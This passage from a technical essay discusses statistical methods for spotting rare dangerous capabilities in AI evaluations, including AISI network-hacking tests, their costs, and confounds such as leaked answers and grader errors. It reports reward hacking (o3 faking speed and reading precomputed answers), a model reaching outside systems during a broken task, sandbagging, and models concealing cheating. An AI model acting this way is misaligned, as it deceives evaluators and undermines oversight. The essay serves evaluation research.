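The forecast fails if the evaluation does not include the kind of request that causes the worst behaviour. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper proposes training the model so that its tail follows the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but it requires being able to retrain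 the model.

These forecasts extend from tested tasks to untested ones, so they don't solve the problem in the running example, which is to predict rare successes within a cell from ordinary runs. If a capability succeeds in 2% of runs on every task, testing more tasks won't reveal one where the rate is higher.

### Repeated runs in the UK's network tests

AISI's simulated attacks on company networks show what evaluators can learn from about ten runs per cell. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of its ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens (pieces of text). It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the token limit, so its success rate applies only to runs with that limit.

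The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the network in three of ten runs. The later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten. It also finished a second network, which no model had finished before, in three of ten runs.

Ten runs are enough to detect a success that happens often, but not to measure its rate precisely. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same success rate on the first network, a difference at least as large as three successes versus six would still occur about 37% of the time. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

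By December 2026, the results on AISI's hardest network were no longer ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

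On this network, none of these three models was at the stage where successes are rare but observable. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had no chance of success, or a small one that didn't show up in its runs. Looking for rare successes gives an early warning only if some model passes through that stage and evaluators test it often enough then. Measuring partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, can give a warning even when no run succeeds.

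### What it costs, and when a factor model still helps

The cost of repeated runs depends mostly on the task. In the study of flight-delay programs, the cheapest agent in one comparison cost $0.08 a run at list prices, while another agent using the same language model cost $1.86. A run in Irregular's hacking challenge cost $3.81. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest network cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The table gives the cost of running one task enough times to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

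| Success rate | At $0.08 a run | At $3.81 a run | At $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12 | $570 | $25,000 |
| 0.1% | $240 | $11,400 | $500,000 |
| 0.001% | $24,000 | $1.1 million | $50 million |

An evaluator who suspects that a particular model occasionally succeeds at a particular task should run that task many times. At $3.81 a run, finding a 2% success rate would cost about $570. Filling a table of 1,000 tasks and 1,000 models, the size suggested for QFA based on the rule of ten, would cost $3.8 million.

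Evaluators can save money by choosing which tasks to repeat. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tasks with uncertain results and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough. A search for rare successes needs a strict stopping rule, because a task with a 2% success rate has about a two-thirds chance of producing 20 failures in a row, which would make the estimate look stable.

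A factor model is still useful when evaluators can afford only a few runs per cell but have many related tasks. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, a capable model in the running example has no boosted run on about 90% of the tasks, so most cells provide no evidence on their own. But it has about ten boosted runs across all 500. At $3.81 a run, those 500 runs cost about $1,900 per model, compared with $57,000 for 149 runs on every task.

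If the evaluator knows that the capability affects all 100 tasks, the earlier test that counts scores above 60 is enough. With 500 runs per model and a threshold of four such scores, it would catch about 99% of the models with the capability and wrongly flag about 0.5% of those without it. A factor model helps when the evaluator doesn't know which tasks belong together, or when differences in general ability also affect the number of high scores.

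That factor model need not be a quantile model. If *c<sub>it</sub>* is the number of runs above the cutoff out of *K*, the analyst can treat it as a binomial count with success rate *p<sub>it</sub>* and fit

log(*p<sub>it</sub>* / (1 − *p<sub>it</sub>*)) = *a<sub>i</sub>* + λ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>t</sub>*,

where *a<sub>i</sub>* reflects how easy the task is. This is a version of the factor models for pass/fail data, with several runs per cell and room for further factors. It allows for the uncertainty in cells with few runs, and it also works on pass/fail benchmarks. Its main disadvantage is that the analyst has to choose a cutoff for graded scores, preferably before seeing the results. QFA and UFA avoid that choice, but they need graded scores and many more of them in the upper tail.

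## When does a factor in the highest scores indicate a dangerous capability?

Suppose an analyst applies one of these methods to a set of hacking tasks and finds a factor that affects only the highest scores and recurs in fresh runs. Several models then share a trait that raises their best scores on several tasks. The trait could be a hacking capability, but it could also be a larger budget, a memorised answer or a trick that fools the grader.

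### Names come from the analyst

Factor analysis produces loadings and factor values, and the analyst names the factors. With two or more factors, the analyst also partly chooses the loadings, because replacing the factors with mixtures of one another (rotation) doesn't change any prediction. This applies to both the pass/fail model in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* and Chen and Feng's UFA method.

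In an invented example, *f*<sub>1</sub> is general ability and *f*<sub>2</sub> is hacking skill. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and (*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>)/√2, and transforms the loadings in the same way.

| Task | Loadings before rotation | Loadings after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a server | 30 and 20 | 35.4 and 7.1 |
| Translate a report | 30 and 0 | 21.2 and 21.2 |

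For a model with a general ability of 1 and a hacking skill of 2, both sets of loadings predict a 0.99-quantile of 70 on the server task and 30 on the translation task. But after the rotation, the second factor affects the translation task more than the server task, so an analyst probably wouldn't call it hacking skill.

The popular varimax rule chooses the rotation that gives each factor a few large loadings and many small ones. This makes factors easier to name, but it assumes that each trait affects only some of the tasks, which the fit to the data can't confirm. Since rotation leaves the predicted quantiles unchanged, it is safer to report that six models have unusually high predicted quantiles on the hacking tasks than to report a "hacking factor".

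Kearns argues that two earlier studies found factors that mostly reflect model size and gave them misleading names. One study called its largest factor "comprehension", and the other called its factor "artificial general ability". His case is stronger for "comprehension", which has a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so size accounts for about half of its variance. Size accounts for only 25% of the variance in "artificial general ability". Before naming a factor in the highest scores, an analyst should check whether size, release date or developer predicts it equally well.

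### Randomness, budgets and leaked answers

More randomness in how a model chooses its words could raise its best scores but would usually lower its worst ones too. An ordinary model in the running example would need a standard deviation of 21.5 instead of 10 to reach the capable models' 0.99-quantile of 80. Its 0.9-quantile would then be 58, compared with 44 for a capable model, and its 0.1-quantile would be 2, compared with 17. The analyst can check these quantiles and then rerun the models with the same randomness setting.

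A larger token budget or better tools can let a run finish when it would otherwise have stopped halfway. To test directly whether this explains the factor, the analyst can give every model the same budget and tools and see whether the factor disappears. If new runs are too expensive, the analyst can check whether the budgets and tools in the existing runs predict the factor values. A factor that depends on the budget is still a real warning, because an attacker can buy tokens too. But the other models might show the same capability if they had the same budget and tools.

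Leaked test items are harder to rule out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter name that the task description did not mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled the software version that introduced the parameter.

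Models trained on the same public code could have memorised the same answers, which would raise their scores on the same tasks and create a factor. OpenAI's probe showed that some answers leaked, but its report gives no estimate of how many. The best test is to score the models on new, private tasks of the same kind, where a real capability should still raise scores but memorised answers should not.

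### Grader errors

A grader that passes bad work produces high scores that don't reflect capability. Three studies of programming benchmarks re-examined patches (changes to a program's code) that had passed the benchmark's tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on patches from 30 leading agents. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an automated auditor to find inputs on which a passing patch behaves differently from the reference fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models from two families to judge the patches.

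| Study | Passing patches judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 19.8% (2,184 of 11,041) |
| *SWE-Proof* | 26.8% |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 26.1% of 1,854 distinct patches |

Some of the rejected patches may be valid alternatives to the reference fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests were too closely tied to the reference fix. But the judges in the third study could not reach a verdict on another 37.3% of the patches, so its true error rate could be higher.

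Grader errors can also create a factor, because different models make the same mistakes. On one task in Yu and colleagues' study, 25 patches failed to convert a password to text but passed because the original test used only text passwords. If some models make this kind of mistake more often than others, those models will share false successes.

To test for this, the analyst can have experts or an independent set of tests regrade the high-scoring runs. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) use statistical patterns in the scores to choose suspicious items for people to inspect. Inspection matters because a task on which generally weak models do well could be defective or could require a capability that general ability doesn't predict.

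### Exploits of the scoring rule

Models also get falsely high scores by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported early examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, the model found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It also interfered with the timing, so its program appeared almost infinitely fast.

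METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It cheated in about 30% of runs on the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, where it could read the whole scoring function. Cheating in 0.7% of runs is infrequent enough to resemble the rare capabilities that quantile methods are supposed to find.

Cheating rates in 2026 varied widely between models and tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counted attempts, many of which may have failed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes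 on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

A result can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

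Some exploits affect only the best scores by design. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model rerunning the same code to try to get a "lucky measurement". A high-quantile factor could detect this behavior even though the code never improved.

The obvious test is to close the loophole and rerun the same models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports on reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after this change. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) puts deliberate loopholes in 21 text games so that researchers can identify cheating and calculate how often a model wins without it. A model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. This makes one broad cheating factor less likely, but tasks that share a loophole could still produce a narrower one.

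A factor that comes from cheating can still indicate a dangerous capability. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Success by that route would have been evidence that the model could hack real systems, though not much evidence that it could do the intended task.

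### Evidence for a dangerous capability

After ruling out these causes, the analyst can check which tasks have the largest loadings. If the factor reflects a hacking capability, these should be hacking tasks rather than harmless tasks of similar difficulty and format. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks involve hacking, and six of the ten largest loadings are on those 20. If the loadings were randomly ordered, six or more of the top ten would be on hacking tasks only 0.4% of the time. The true probability would be higher if similar tasks tend to have similar loadings for harmless reasons. The analyst should choose the rotation and the list of hazardous tasks before looking at the loadings, because trying many rotations could produce the desired pattern.

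The factor should also predict results on hazardous tasks left out of the analysis. Kearns ran a test of this kind on average scores. He left out each of his 19 groups of questions in turn, used the lowest 80% of scores to estimate how that group related to the factors, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his new statistical model, 1.47 with PCA and 3.56 with model size alone.

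Kearns's model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one group accounts for about 70% of the gap between their averages. A test on rare successes would need many more tasks. It should also compare the factor with general ability and model size, since a factor that predicts no better than these adds no evidence of a separate capability.

Reading the high-scoring runs gives the most direct evidence, because an expert can see whether the model solved the problem, used a leaked answer or fooled the grader. METR first looked for cheating on RE-Bench by checking runs with unusually high scores. It found many more cases when it read every run on the affected tasks, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores.

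METR also compared this search of high scores with an automated monitor on runs by an older Claude model. The search found three cases of cheating and the monitor found four, including two that both found. If the methods missed cases independently, the standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six, which suggests that both methods missed about one case, but the numbers are too small for a reliable estimate. Missed cheating matters for a factor in the highest scores mainly if the cheating succeeded.

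Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the transcripts of its runs. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either.

Finally, a real capability should become more reliable when the model gets help, such as better instructions, suitable tools, more time or extra training. If this help raises the success rate on hacking tasks from 2% to 20% but barely changes results on matched harmless tasks, a hacking capability becomes a more plausible explanation. The analyst still has to read the new successes to check for cheating, which better tools and more time can also make easier.

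### What a missing factor means

A capability may be present even if an analyst finds no factor. Only one model may have it, and then it cannot form a factor even with enough data. The instructions may also be too poor for any model to show what it can do. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* provides evidence from programming tasks whose tests required something the description omitted. When the researchers added the missing requirement, the number of passes in eight attempts rose by an average of 2.1. It did not change on tasks they had left alone.

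Such defects are most common on tasks where the scores suggest that the model lacks a capability. By the same study's assessment, the tests could reject correct solutions on 74% of the tasks that the model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. OpenAI chose 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. That figure therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

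A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this selectively, it has to recognise that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, which makes sandbagging possible but is not evidence that it happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in the alignment tests does not establish reliability, partly because of what the company found about the model's awareness of evaluations.

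If a model held back in every run, its scores would not show the capability at all. If it held back in 98% of runs, the other 2% would look like rare successes, and the analyst would underestimate how reliably the model could use the capability when it didn't hold back. Better instructions might not reveal the capability in such a model, but extra training on the tasks might.

### How developers and institutes judge thresholds now

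AI companies set thresholds at which a dangerous capability requires stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet this threshold. The time horizon estimates differed too much to support that conclusion, so METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

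Time horizons usually describe what models do fairly often. Metavert reports METR's estimates for the best public models in early 2026, which are about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 1.5 hours at 80%. Neither figure describes tasks that a model completes in 2% of runs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also summarises capabilities by average success rates, but AISI's network tests count complete successes as well as average progress.

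Evaluators do pay attention to the best runs. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and Anthropic's staff checked every Mythos Preview run that received the maximum score. AISI also tries to bring out a model's full abilities by testing it with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, as its *Incident Report* explains.

For broader risks, the final decision depends on expert judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside four companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence for this assessment, including six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, private information from the companies, and a METR researcher's attempts over several weeks to defeat Anthropic's monitoring.

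A factor in the highest scores could help such experts decide which models and runs to examine. It would be a poor threshold by itself, because one verified success is enough to show that a model can do the task, whether or not other models can.

### A test with planted capabilities

Researchers could test how well each method works by planting a harmless capability in some models. An organiser could create tasks with an optional encrypted hint that is worth about 50 points. The organiser would take 100 open models and train copies of 50 of them to break the cipher. For each run by one of these 50, software would use the trained copy with 2% probability and the original otherwise. If the trained copies always break the cipher, the success rate is exactly 2%. Training a single model to succeed in 2% of its runs would be much less precise.

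The organiser would remove all labels before giving the scores to the analysts. Some tables would contain no planted capability, and others would contain a rival cause, such as leaked answers or a scoring loophole. The analysts would have to state how many factors they found, which models and tasks each factor affected, and what they thought had caused it. The organiser would reveal what each table contained only after the analysts had responded.

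Each method should get the same number of runs. With 100 models and 100,000 runs, the organiser could run each model once on each of 1,000 tasks or ten times on each of 100 tasks. The table gives the earlier ratio of half-gap to noise for both designs, assuming the scores otherwise match the running example.

| Analysis | 1,000 tasks, one run per cell | 100 tasks, ten runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
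| PCA on mean scores | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| PCA on the share of runs above 60 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| QFA at the 0.99 level, using every run | 0.145 | 0.46 |
| *Ratio needed for detection* | *0.056* | *0.100* |

The threshold formula predicts that PCA on mean scores will fail with 1,000 tasks and narrowly succeed with 100. QFA has the highest ratios, but the formula is least reliable for QFA because each task has on average only one score above its 0.99-quantile in the first design and ten in the second. For UFA, the test would show whether pooling quantile levels, including some above 0.98, helps or only adds noise.

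At $0.08 a run, the lowest price in the flight-delay study, each design would cost $8,000 plus training. The organiser could then repeat the test at success rates of 5%, 0.5% and 0.1% to find the rate at which each method begins to miss the capability.
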